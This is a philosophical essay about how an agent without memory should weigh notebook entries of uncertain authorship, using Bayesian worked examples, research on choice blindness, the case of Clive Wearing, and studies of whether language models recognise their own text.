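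If the keeper wrote the line, the well may be safe even though the traveller has never been near it. If she took the "I" to mean herself, she would be right about the water but wrong to think that she had been there before or that her own kit had produced the result. She would also be relying on her confidence in her own testing, when the result depends on how carefully the keeper tests.

For other entries the mistake could be more serious. The table assumes that each entry was true when somebody wrote it.

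| Entry | What follows whoever wrote it | What follows if the traveller wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| "I tested well 3. The water is safe." | Somebody tested a well they called 3, and its water was safe at the time. | She has tested it herself. |
| "Nuts make me ill." | Nuts make somebody ill. | She should avoid nuts. |
| "I owe the keeper ten coins." | Somebody owed him ten coins. | She owed him ten coins, and still does unless she has paid. |
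| "The market is today." | There was a market on the day of writing. | Nothing more, because she needs the date. |

Suppose a guest with a nut allergy picks up the traveller's notebook by mistake and writes the second entry. He is honest and well informed, and nobody alters the line afterwards. The traveller will still form a false belief if she takes "me" to mean herself. So the authorship of a first-person entry is evidence about whether the writer was reliable, and it also determines whom the entry is about. Treating the writer as one more witness addresses reliability, but the traveller can't finish interpreting the entry until she knows whether she wrote it.

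Hedden's view can accommodate this, because he allows personal identity to matter as something we can have evidence about. The traveller may not even need to know about strict identity. Suppose the woman in the teletransporter was carrying a notebook, and the machine copied that too. Both copies of the woman open their notebooks and read "Nuts make me ill." Both should avoid nuts, without having to settle which of them, if either, is the woman who wrote it, because their bodies match hers down to the last molecule.

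### Throwing evidence away

If past beliefs have no authority over present ones, it is hard to say what is wrong with discarding evidence. Jennifer Rose Carr, in *Don't Stop Believing*, describes a man with firm opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them, unintentionally loses all trace of it, and goes on as confidently as before. Carr calls this a standard example of irrationality, but the irrationality shows only when we compare his opinions across time, because at each moment they fit the evidence he then has.

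Hedden accepts the consequence. He considers someone whose prejudice makes them forget the evidence against a view they want to be true. He can criticise them for the prejudice while it lasts, but once it has gone, he thinks neither they nor their belief is necessarily irrational, although they would be better off with the lost evidence.

Carr also imagines someone whose beliefs are all replaced at random every minute. When asked where she is from, she says Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. At every instant her beliefs fit with one another and with her experiences. If rationality concerns only single moments, she is ideally rational, which seems absurd. Carr thinks a person should change her beliefs only in response to new evidence, and that someone who accepts this can count all the evidence she has ever received as hers, even if she can no longer access it.

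By that standard the traveller falls short of the ideal each morning, because yesterday's strip is part of her evidence and she has lost the belief it supported. Carr compares someone whose memories keep getting scrambled to someone who has taken a drug that makes him believe contradictions. Both are doing the best they can, but neither is ideally rational. That may be fair, but the standard doesn't tell the traveller what to do with the entry. Her full evidence supports the entry if the strip showed clean water, and is against it if the strip showed foul water and the keeper rewrote the result. She can't tell which happened, so she is in the same position as the reader of Barnett's two entries.

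The objection is stronger if we look at the evening before. Suppose the traveller finds well 3 foul, is annoyed because it is the nearest, and tears out the page. In the morning she finds no note about well 3 and assumes, as one usually would at a guesthouse, that the water is fine. Her reasoning that morning seems sound. Hedden could criticise the act of tearing out the page, or her disposition to do such things, but over the two days she has still evaded evidence, much as the man in Carr's example did. If she knows she is inclined to do this, she should treat the absence of bad news in her notebook as only weak evidence that the water is good.

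### Reasoning that takes time

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) compares Hedden's reasoning with Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At any instant an arrow occupies one place and isn't moving, but it doesn't follow that the arrow never moves, because motion takes time. Similarly, even if your present mind settles what you ought to believe at each instant, some requirements of rationality may apply only to stretches of time. A police officer's order "Don't move!" applies in this way, since nobody can break it in an instant.

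Podgorski focuses on processes that take time, such as reasoning. In his example, his friend Minnie is a liar who loves breaking promises, but she superstitiously keeps any she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she has promised to come to his party. He starts forming the belief that she will come, but forgets the date at the moment he finishes. His evidence then suggests that she won't come. Yet it would have been bizarre for him to conclude that she won't, because throughout his reasoning he had excellent evidence that she would.

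In another example, lightning interrupts a woman halfway through her reasoning and makes her forget her evidence. Elsewhere, lightning gives a second woman the same evidence and puts her brain into the state of someone halfway through the same reasoning, which she then completes. The first woman's mental states before the strike, followed by the second woman's after it, form the same series as in a person who reasons normally. But neither woman has formed a belief in response to evidence, so doing that must take more than the right series of states.

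These examples count against the idea that rationality is only about instants. They also apply to what the traveller does within a day. If she notices at nine that somebody has scraped the page and starts working out what this means, she shouldn't ignore the scraping just because it slips her mind as she reaches her conclusion. The overnight case is different because Podgorski's processes are continuous causal patterns of mental states, and only ink on paper links yesterday's test to this morning's belief. He also grants that someone who has lost evidence may have to give up a belief from then on, and he says he won't dispute Impartiality, which he regards as well motivated. So even if he is right about reasoning, the traveller has no reason to favour an entry because she wrote it.

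### Keeping a belief when the evidence gets worse

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that people should sometimes keep beliefs that their present evidence no longer supports. Suppose you build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat and switch it on. It has the same apparent memories as you. On some accounts of evidence, it also has the same evidence, so you can no longer tell from your evidence which of the two you are. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the ordinary person, because you were confident before, you knew exactly what would happen, and nothing you have learned since counts against it.

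Somebody who became unsure would also be easy to exploit. Suppose that on Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if you once went to school. On Saturday, unsure whether you are the new duplicate, you sell it back for 60 cents. You have lost 30 cents, and the buyer didn't need to know anything that you didn't. Similarly, just after testing well 3, the traveller might buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the water is safe, then sell it for less the next morning because her only evidence is an unsigned note.

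Hedden replies that betting arguments of this kind assume what he denies. Two people with different opinions can each bet sensibly and lose money between them, and nobody concludes that either was irrational. He thinks the same can happen to one person at two times. Schwarz has a good reply in the case of the brain in the vat, which is that you could simply have kept your belief. The traveller couldn't, because her belief was gone by the time she woke up. She could adopt a policy of believing her notes as firmly as if she had just done the tests, but then anyone who forged a note could exploit her.

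Schwarz's objection doesn't depend on forgetting. In another of his cases, a coin has a 99 per cent chance of landing heads. On heads, you go into one of 100 identical rooms, and a machine splits your friend Pedro into 99 copies who fill the rest. On tails, the machine splits you into 99 copies, and Pedro goes into the remaining room. You wake up and see that you aren't Pedro. Schwarz thinks you should still be 99 per cent confident of heads, since you expected to wake up like this either way. Someone who reasoned only from present evidence would consider that 1 room in 100 holds a non-Pedro on heads, and 99 in 100 on tails. They would then give the two possibilities equal weight, 0.99 × 0.01 against 0.01 × 0.99, and their confidence in heads would drop to one half.

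This is a serious problem for the view that beliefs should always match present evidence. But the remedy is to keep a credence you already have, and the traveller wakes with none about well 3. Schwarz describes his rules as governing how one state of mind should develop into the next, not as advice to someone who wakes up wondering what to believe. He adds that ideally rational agents never forget, but that forgetting can be reasonable for creatures with limited minds. What they should believe after forgetting depends partly on their particular limitations.

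Schwarz reaches the conclusion one would expect from Hedden about an agent who can't retain what it learns. In his example, a treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. On Monday you see inside the red chest and on Tuesday inside the green one. If you see the treasure on either day, an experimenter puts you that night into the state you would have been in had the chest been empty. You know all this. On Wednesday you will remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is, so Schwarz recommends giving each chest a credence of one third.

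The case works the same way if you keep a notebook and the experimenter replaces any page that mentions treasure. On Wednesday the notebook will read "Red: empty. Green: empty." If the treasure is in the blue chest, nobody has touched the notebook, and both entries are authentic and true. They still give you no reason to favour the blue chest, because you would read the same words if the treasure were in the red or green chest.

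## How much an entry of uncertain authorship should change a belief

As the treasure example shows, an entry supports a claim only to the extent that the reader would be more likely to find it if the claim were true than if it were false. For the traveller, that depends on who might have written the entry and how often each possible writer gets things wrong. If she can put numbers on these, she can use Bayes' theorem to calculate her credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that well 3 is safe.

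### Two possible authors

Suppose the traveller knows that 70 per cent of the wells in the region are safe, so her credence that well 3 is safe is 0.7 before she opens the notebook. She thinks that either she or a hostile writer made the entry. Her tests are imperfect, so she writes "safe" for 95 per cent of safe wells and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. The hostile writer wants to mislead her, and writes "safe" for 20 per cent of safe wells and 90 per cent of unsafe ones. Before she reads what the entry says about the water, the probability that she wrote it is q.

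She first works out how likely she was to find the word "safe" in each case, averaging over the two authors:

**If the water is safe: S = 0.95q + 0.2(1 − q)**

**If the water is unsafe: U = 0.10q + 0.9(1 − q)**

Bayes' theorem then gives her new credence:

**P(water is safe, given the entry "safe") = 0.7S / (0.7S + 0.3U)**

If she is 90 per cent sure that she wrote the entry, S is 0.875 and U is 0.18, so her credence rises from 0.7 to 0.919. If she were certain that she wrote it, her credence would rise to 0.957. If she thinks the two authors are equally likely, it rises only to 0.729. When q is about 0.45, S and U are equal and the entry gives her no information about the water. Below that value, reading "safe" should make her less confident that the water is safe. The value does not depend on what proportion of the region's wells are safe.

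The word "safe" is evidence about who wrote the entry as well as about the well. With 70 per cent of wells safe, the traveller writes "safe" in 69.5 per cent of her entries and the hostile writer does so in 41 per cent of his. Finding "safe" therefore raises the probability that the entry is hers from 0.9 to 0.938. Her credence that the well is safe would be 0.957 if she knew the entry was hers and 0.341 if she knew it was the hostile writer's, and averaging these with the updated probabilities of authorship gives 0.919. Averaging them with the original weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.895, which is too low.

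The calculation assumes there are only two possible authors, that she reads the word correctly and that the water hasn't changed since. It also assumes that the hostile writer is equally likely to interfere with entries about safe and unsafe wells, which is doubtful. Suppose he interferes only when a well is unsafe, and 90 per cent of all entries are still hers. Then she wrote every entry about a safe well, but he wrote a third of the entries about unsafe wells, and her credence that a well is safe after reading "safe" is 0.858.

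The result depends even more on who the other writer might be. The table gives results for three alternatives to the hostile writer: someone who writes "safe" or "unsafe" at random, an honest but careless guest who writes "safe" for 80 per cent of safe wells and 30 per cent of unsafe ones, and an honest guest who tests as well as the traveller does.

| Other possible author | Entry certainly hers | 0.9 chance hers | 0.5 chance hers | Entry certainly the other's |
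|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile writer | 0.957 | 0.919 | 0.729 | 0.341 |
| Random writer | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.849 | 0.700 |
| Careless honest guest | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Equally careful honest guest | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.957 |

The traveller has no reason to care who wrote "The water is safe" if the only other person with access is as honest and careful as she is. The calculation fits well with Hedden's Impartiality, since a writer's identity affects the answer only through the two error rates. If she suspects a careless guest, even complete uncertainty about authorship does little harm. Only the hostile writer can lower her credence below where it started.

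### Random sources and hostile ones

Philosophers and psychologists have built similar models for witnesses whose reliability is in doubt. One of the best known comes from a 2003 book by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In its basic version, as Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) explain in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable source's report is no more informative than a coin flip. A traveller who reasoned this way would have a credence of 0.978 if she were 90 per cent sure the source was reliable and 0.875 if 50 per cent sure. However little she trusted the source, her credence would never fall below 0.7.

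The philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model allows for a source that is reliably wrong. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, compare such a source to a used-car dealer whose praise for one of two cars is a reason to prefer the other. In their experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and rated it again after learning whether it came from a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable sources raised the ratings and unreliable ones lowered them. Olsson and Angere's model allows for this result, but Bovens and Hartmann's basic model does not.

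The right model for the notebook depends on what the traveller is worried about. Spilt drinks and bored children writing in it cause errors unrelated to whether the water is safe, but a keeper who sells water from well 3 has a reason to write "safe" specifically when the water is unsafe.

For a single entry, she can ignore the question of who wrote it once she has S and U. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) starts from a source that works like a medical test, with one rate of true positives and another of false positives. A notebook that is 90 per cent likely to be hers works like a test with a true positive rate of 87.5 per cent and a false positive rate of 18 per cent. With two entries, this simplification can give badly wrong results, because the same person may have written both.

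### Surprising content

Suppose three guests have fallen ill after drinking from well 3, and the traveller's credence that the well is safe has dropped to 0.05. Before opening the notebook, she is 90 per cent sure that any entry about this well would be hers. She then opens it and reads "safe".

If she wrote the entry, the chance of finding "safe" was 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.14, because she would nearly always have found the water foul. If the hostile writer wrote it, the chance was 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.87. He was about six times as likely as she was to write "safe", so the probability that the entry is hers falls from 0.9 to about 0.60. Her credence that the water is safe still rises, from 0.05 to 0.20. If she had been certain that the entry was hers, it would have risen only to 0.33.

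So the traveller should become more confident in what the entry claims and more doubtful that she wrote it. With these error rates, an entry of "safe" is evidence that she didn't write it whenever she initially gave the water less than about a 0.52 probability of being safe.

People seem to reason like this about experts. Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people how likely a stock-market crash was within six months, and the average answer was 32 per cent. After reading that an economist was completely certain of a crash, the participants became more confident that it would happen and rated the economist as less reliable than before. The evidence from Collins and colleagues is more mixed. Unexpected claims lowered a source's perceived reliability in one of their experiments, but a replication was inconclusive. In another experiment, people found a neutral claim less convincing when the speaker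 had previously said something unexpected rather than something expected.

The traveller must count the surprise only once. Her first calculation already took the entry into account, so recalculating her credence in the water with q lowered to 0.60 would give 0.07, which is far too low. She should use 0.60 only for other entries that the same person may have written.

The entries most useful to her are those that correct a confident mistake, since an entry that agrees with what she already believes changes little. But this reasoning makes a correction look like a forgery. She can reduce the problem by recording why she reached a surprising result, which may make the result less surprising when she reads it later. For example, "Safe again since the keeper cleaned it out on Monday" would explain how the guests' illness and a clean test could both be real, and she could ask the other guests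 about the cleaning.

### Two entries that agree

Suppose now that the traveller starts at 0.7 again and finds "safe" on two pages, each recording a separate test of well 3. If the authors of the two pages are independent, with a 0.9 chance for each page that it is hers, she can multiply the chances for each page:

**0.7 × 0.875² / (0.7 × 0.875² + 0.3 × 0.18²) = 0.982**

If the same person wrote both pages, the 0.9 applies to the pair, so she has to square each possible author's chance of writing "safe" before averaging. The chance of finding "safe" on both pages is 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.816, if the water is safe, and 0.9 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09, if it isn't. Her credence that the water is safe is then 0.955.

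The water is two and a half times as likely to be unsafe in the one-hand case, at 4.5 per cent against 1.8. Nearly all of that 4.5 per cent comes from the possibility that the hostile writer wrote both pages, and a second page from him adds almost no evidence to the first. If he wrote "safe" for 95 per cent of unsafe wells instead of 90, no number of agreeing pages in one hand could raise her confidence that the water is safe above 0.955. If somebody copied the second page from the first, her confidence should stay at 0.919.

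Agreement can also be worthless when the authors are independent. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, describes proofs by Michael Huemer, Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann that, under certain conditions, agreement between reports cannot make a claim more probable. For example, if each page of the notebook has only a 0.45 chance of being the traveller's own, each is uninformative alone, and ten independent pages that all read "safe" would leave her belief at 0.7.

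People recognise that shared origins matter, though they don't always act on it. In the study by Madsen and colleagues, participants who had lowered their rating of the first economist raised it again when two more economists also predicted a crash. On learning that all three had attended the same school, they became less confident in the economists and in the crash, especially if the school had a poor reputation. In a later experiment, *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025), 465 people were asked to investigate a warehouse fire. Most preferred to hear from a second expert who hadn't seen the first expert's report. Yet the reports changed their minds about arson by about the same amount whether or not the second expert had seen the first report. The design may partly explain this, because everyone read both versions and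 had to imagine having read only one.

The traveller is more likely to make this mistake than the fire investigators were. They knew who had seen whose report, but she can't remember whether she tested the well twice or copied an old result. Anyone who could change one page could usually have changed the other, so 0.955 is normally a safer figure for her than 0.982.

### What is at stake in drinking

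Whether the traveller should drink depends on how good or bad the outcomes would be, as well as on her credence. Suppose she counts a good drink as worth 1, falling ill as −9 and going without as 0. If p is her credence that the water is safe, drinking is worth p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. At 0.919 she should drink, though the average gain is only 0.19. If illness were 99 times as bad as the drink is good, she would need a credence above 0.99, and neither one entry nor two would be enough.

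Suppose she can test the water first with a perfect kit. She would drink only if it was safe, for an average gain of 0.919. The test is therefore worth 0.919 − 0.19, or about 0.73 of the value of the drink, and she should test if the time and trouble would be a smaller loss to her than that. Her own kit, with its usual error rates, would be worth less, about 0.61, provided that its errors today are independent of its earlier ones.

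| What she has found | Credence | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "safe" entry, 0.5 chance hers | 0.729 | Go without | 0.73 |
| One "safe" entry, 0.9 chance hers | 0.919 | Drink | 0.73 |
| Two "safe" entries, one hand | 0.955 | Drink | 0.41 |
| Two "safe" entries, independent authors | 0.982 | Drink | 0.16 |

A test is most valuable when it is most likely to change a decision with serious consequences, so its value peaks at the threshold of 0.9 and falls on either side. The table also shows the effect of mistaking one author for two: if a test is worth doing only when its value exceeds 0.3, a traveller who wrongly treats the two entries as independent will skip it when she should do it.

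Instead of testing the water, she could find out who wrote the entry. Suppose an honest witness can tell her for certain. If she wrote it herself, she drinks, with a credence of 0.957 that the water is safe. If the hostile writer did, she goes without. The witness's answer is worth about 0.34 on average, less than half as much as a perfect test of the water, because she might have misread her strip even if she wrote the entry. But asking a witness may be much quicker, and the answer may help her judge every other entry in the same handwriting.

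Warnings need less support than reassurances. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that a well is safe, then finds an entry that reads "unsafe". Because the entry is surprising, the probability that she wrote it falls from 0.9 to 0.52. She should still think it about 74 per cent likely that the water is safe, but that is well short of the 90 per cent she needs to drink it. The entry is therefore enough to stop her drinking, at least until she can test the well, even though the odds that she wrote it are nearly even. This also makes it easier for a hostile writer to keep her away from a safe well than to get her to drink from an unsafe one.

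### Where the starting numbers come from

Reductionists and anti-reductionists can both accept this arithmetic. They disagree about how the traveller may choose her starting numbers, especially the 0.9 for authorship and the 0.95 and 0.10 for her own testing. Reductionists want her to support them with evidence. Anti-reductionists let her start with favourable values and lower them if she finds a reason to. This translation is rough, because Burge's principle concerns what a person may believe, not what credence she should have, and a reductionist with no evidence might refuse to name a number at all. But suppose the anti-reductionist starts with q at 0.9 and the reductionist, who has no evidence, starts with it at 0.5. After reading "safe", the anti-reductionist has a credence of 0.919 and drinks, while the reductionist has a credence of 0.729 and doesn't.

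The anti-reductionist's starting value has to stay below 1 because, as Haenni and Hartmann point out, no number of reports can shift someone who begins with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A traveller who was completely certain that every entry was hers would likewise have to explain away the scraped paper, however suspicious it looked.

The two readers' beliefs can converge if they can check entries against the facts. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this outcome-based updating, and gives the example of comparing a pregnancy test's results with who turns out to be pregnant. Suppose one person wrote the whole notebook, and both readers test three other wells today and find all three entries correct. The traveller's entries would be right 93.5 per cent of the time and the hostile writer's 17 per cent, so each correct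 entry multiplies the odds that the notebook is hers by 5.5. After three, both readers are more than 99 per cent sure that it is hers, and their credences in well 3 are nearly equal, at 0.957 and 0.955, despite their different starting beliefs.

The readers continue to disagree if the hostile writer falsifies only what they cannot check. His checkable entries are then right as often as hers, so each success multiplies the odds by 1, and a thousand successes would leave the readers at 0.919 and 0.729. Economists have studied a more general version of this problem. According to a classic argument by the statistician Leonard Savage, people who see the same informative signals will eventually agree, provided that none of them has ruled out the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this can fail if people are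 even slightly unsure what the signals mean. In their example, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers in it looks impressive and one with five looks better, but a candidate with 2,000 would make the president doubt the description of the journal. Two presidents could count the same papers and draw different conclusions.

More entries about well 3 may help even without any checks. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) note in *Knowledge through social networks* that people who misjudge the quality of their evidence still approach the truth if they have plenty of it, the items are independent, and they are right about whether each item counts for or against a claim. Suppose the notebook contains 20 separate tests of well 3, 19 reading "safe" and one "unsafe", and a reader treats their authors as independent. If she starts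 with q at 0.5 for each entry, she ends with a credence of 0.966 that the water is safe, close to the near-certainty of a reader who starts at 0.9. But a third reader, who starts at 0.3 because someone has warned her about forgers, takes every "safe" as evidence of danger and ends up more than 99.9 per cent sure that the water is unsafe.

All three readers began with the same opinion of the well. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, also find that people's opinions can diverge after they see the same evidence, merely because they began with different views of its source. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that the opinions of ideally rational people can still diverge even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

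A reader who can't check any entries might instead judge the notebook by how plausible they are, applying the reasoning about surprise to a long series. Von Sydow and colleagues call this belief-based updating. They tested it with simulated agents that received reports about a single claim and adjusted their trust in each source by how well its reports fitted what they already believed. When the sources were right only a third of the time, the agents' beliefs moved away from the truth, and agents with fixed trust did equally badly. In the 2024 simulations by Hahn and colleagues, revising trust in this way also drove some agents to opposite extremes, even when they never communicated, whereas agents with fixed trust split like this only when they communicated.

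An agent that starts out trusting a consistently misleading source comes to believe what it reports, and then takes each further report as confirmation that the source is good. Von Sydow and colleagues report that agents did somewhat better when they started out knowing how often claims of that kind were true, as the traveller knows that 70 per cent of wells are safe. But Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, identify conditions in which no strategy for estimating the quality of evidence will help.

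### The cost of habitual distrust

The traveller can't always work out how far to trust her notes, so she might make a habit of distrusting them. *On Defecting On Yourself*, a forum essay, argues that double-checking your own past work as if a stranger had done it systematically underrates that work, though it feels responsible. If the traveller wrote the entry and has every reason to think so, treating it as equally likely to have come from a hostile writer lowers her credence that the well is safe from 0.957 to 0.729, and she goes thirsty when she could probably have drunk safely.

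The essay compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma between one person's earlier and later selves. Each self does better by looking after itself, but all would be better off if they cooperated. Someone terrified of poison can always justify testing the next meal because one test is a small nuisance, though a lifetime of tests is a large one. The person would like to test just this once, but tomorrow's self will be much the same and will reason the same way. The essay concludes that the only two equilibria, meaning patterns that no single self has a reason to depart from, are always worrying and never worrying.

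That seems too strong. If a perfect test takes 0.5 from the traveller's payoff, it is worth doing exactly when her credence is between 0.5 and about 0.944. She could follow that rule every day without ending up testing everything.

The essay's idea works better if it includes the effort of keeping good notes. Suppose that nobody can tamper with the notebook, and that the traveller has just tested well 3. She can record the result carefully or scribble something no better than a guess. If she expects to rely on the entry, care is worthwhile, because she can later drink or leave the well alone as the entry indicates, without another test. This gains her about 0.40 each morning on average. But if she expects to test the water every morning regardless, care is wasted effort, so she scribbles. The entry is then worthless, and she is right to test every morning, for an average gain of only 0.20.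 Each pattern sustains itself, but she is better off in the first one as long as the effort of careful notes reduces her gain by less than the difference.

The traveller can't remember, as an ordinary person could, whether she has been writing carefully. But her habits persist overnight along with her other skills, so if she is inclined to write carefully this evening, that is some evidence that she wrote carefully yesterday.

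Trust of this kind also gives other people a reason to interfere. Once the keeper learns that she drinks without testing whenever the notebook reads "safe", he gains more from forging an entry, so q may fall. Given the hostile writer's error rates and a penalty of 0.5 for testing, she should skip the test only if she is at least 97 per cent sure that the entry is hers.

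## Whether a reader can recognise its own writing

Suppose the traveller starts out thinking that she and the hostile writer are equally likely to have written an entry. To be 97 per cent sure that it is hers, she needs a sign that appears about 32 times as often in her own entries as in his. If she can't test the water and must choose between drinking and going without, 85 per cent is enough, and the sign need only be about six times as common in her entries. These figures hold even if she gives an entry no special credit just for being hers.

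Her handwriting, spelling and favourite phrases might provide such a sign. But she could mistake somebody else's words for her own, or reject words that are hers.

### Accepting altered answers

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that an outcome differs from the choice one made. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale and then explain some of their ratings. Before the explanations, the researchers secretly replaced two of the statements with their opposites. The originals were on a lightly glued slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when people turned the page, uncovering the reversed versions. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

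Participants caught fewer than half of the reversals. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with strong opinions, who had chosen one end of the scale, did better but still missed nearly a third of the reversals. Those who noticed something wrong almost never suspected a trick. They said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. If the traveller reacted in the same way to a forged line, she would blame her own carelessness, correct the line and go on trusting the rest of the notebook.

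An entry about a well records a fact, not an opinion that may shift while a person explains it. *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) tested people's reports of facts. Online, 180 students watched a slideshow in which somebody steals a woman's wallet, then answered ten questions about it on 15-point scales. Later they saw their answers again, but Cochran had moved three of them by four points. A student who had put the thief's height at five feet ten might now read six feet, or five feet eight. Cochran told half of the students that the answers were their own and the other half that they came from another participant. After another break, everyone answered the ten questions again.

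Cochran left out 15 students who had failed simple attention checks. Of the other 165, only seven (4 per cent) mentioned anything related to the study's purpose when asked at the end whether something had seemed odd. The figure rises to 36 per cent if it includes everyone who found anything odd or who picked the right purpose from a list of four. That is almost certainly too high, because about a quarter of people would pick the right purpose by guessing. The true detection rate probably lies between the two.

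Altering a student's answer moved their second answer to that question about one point towards the alteration on average, while second answers to the other questions didn't drift in either direction. Students changed 61 per cent of the altered answers, compared with 41 per cent of the rest, and when they changed an altered answer, they moved it towards the alteration 81.5 per cent of the time. Cochran chose the direction of each alteration at random, so some alterations must have brought students closer to the truth. The experiment therefore measures how far a false record influences people, not how much less accurate it makes them.

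Students' answers changed by a larger amount when they believed that the altered report was another person's. The label made no significant difference when Cochran also took the direction of the changes into account, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust strangers more than themselves. Cochran suggests that the larger changes may have occurred because students could check only their own reports against memory. Someone who reads "you said six feet" may remember having said something else, but someone who reads that another participant said six feet has no reason to object, since witnesses often disagree.

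The supposed stranger was also unusually believable, because seven of the stranger's ten answers matched the student's own exactly. One student remarked on the resemblance. Still, the experiment suggests that people don't accept a report more readily just because somebody tells them it is their own. It doesn't show how much they would trust their own report if they had forgotten making it.

Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) report in *Self-delivered misinformation* that the published version of Cochran's work adds an experiment in which people picked a suspect from a set of photographs. The researchers later showed some of them a different photograph and presented it as the one they had picked. Among those who didn't notice, 54 per cent changed their choice when they picked again, and 57 per cent of these changes were to the photograph they had wrongly been shown. So roughly three in ten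 of the people who missed the switch changed their identification to match it.

Cochran's first experiment measured detection too loosely to establish whether people had to miss an alteration to be influenced by it. Stille and colleagues tested this face to face. They showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked them to mark on a line how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as that the older kidnapper wore glasses. While one experimenter chatted with the participant, the other peeled off stickers carrying the original marks and made new marks, altering three answers by more than half the line's length on average. Most participants accepted altered answers and explained why they had given them. Most of these participants later changed their recollection to match, but few people changed their recollection when nobody had altered the answer.

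Other researchers have found much less blindness. Stille and colleagues mention a field study in which people missed 41 per cent of switched photographs, and later experiments with filmed crimes in which at most 6 per cent of participants were fooled. When researchers altered people's answers about their own past misbehaviour, only 10 per cent of the alterations went unnoticed. The rate evidently depends a lot on the situation, so the traveller can't rely on the figure from any one study. A warning on the cover of her notebook might not help either, since *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that warned participants noticed altered choices sooner, but no more often.

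Poor memory doesn't fully explain choice blindness, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, which points out that people can miss a switch only minutes after choosing. But all of these participants had some memory to compare with the altered answer, because they had recently seen the crime or formed the opinion, and had given the original answer themselves. The traveller has no such memory, so she would probably do worse than Cochran's students at spotting a change, unless it conflicted with something she could see or already knew. Since she has no memory of the test for a false entry to distort, the entry becomes her only account of it.

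### Rejecting authentic entries

Clive Wearing, who kept writing in his diary that he had just woken up, made the opposite mistake. In the transcript of a documentary from the publisher Macmillan, his wife Deborah describes how he would look at an entry from two minutes earlier and say, "I wasn't awake then. That wasn't me." He crossed out the old entries and underlined the newest. Wilson's clinical follow-up, *The Man Who Has Just Woken Up* (2006), reports that Wearing had been recording his awakening many times a day for twenty years.

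Radiolab's *Clive* (2010) includes a film recording in which Deborah shows Wearing an entry and asks if the writing is his. "Yes it is, but I know nothing about it at all," he answers. She asks how the entry got there, and he says, "I did it." Moments later he insists that he has never seen the book. His handwriting was good evidence that he had been awake and had written the entry, but he gave more weight to not remembering it.

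The traveller would not remember the entry whoever wrote it, so her failure to remember should not change the probability she assigns to being its author. A person with an ordinary memory who did not remember a diary entry from yesterday would have good reason to suspect a forger. A resetting agent that reasoned the same way would reject every authentic entry it read.

Amnesia doesn't have to lead to Wearing's error. According to Sacks, most amnesiacs draw plausible conclusions from the clues around them. He suspects that Wearing's memory was too short for him to reason at all. Wilson and Wearing (1995), in *Prisoner of Consciousness*, write that his illness had also damaged his general knowledge, which an agent keeps when its memory resets. Two of the three patients described by Servais and colleagues thought it peculiar that they felt they had just woken up, while the third, like Wearing,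 didn't seem to question the feeling.

### Asking a language model about its own text

When researchers show a language model a text in a fresh session and ask whether it wrote it, the model is in much the same position as the traveller in the morning. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews early studies in which several models recognised summaries or continuations they had written, without special training for the task. In one study, a small Llama 3 model trained to act as an assistant succeeded at a range of recognition tasks, while the version without that training did poorly.

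Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, set a harder test. They had ten models from different companies write 100 short texts each, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays, then asked every model whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts. They ran the test once with texts of about 100 words and again with texts of about 500 words. Since each model had written only a tenth of the texts, it could be right 90 per cent of the time by always answering no. On average the models did worse, judging 82.1 per cent of the shorter texts and 72.3 per cent of the longer ones correctly, although one would expect a longer text to contain more clues.

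The models failed in different ways. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed a text, so they rejected nearly everything they had written. In one explanation, GPT-5 reasoned that it was better not to claim authorship without being certain. GLM claimed nearly half of all the texts, most of which other models had written. If a reader claims half of all texts regardless of who wrote them, it says "yes" to other people's texts as often as to its own. Such a "yes" would leave the traveller's odds unchanged, when she needs a sign at least six times as common in her own entries as in other people's.

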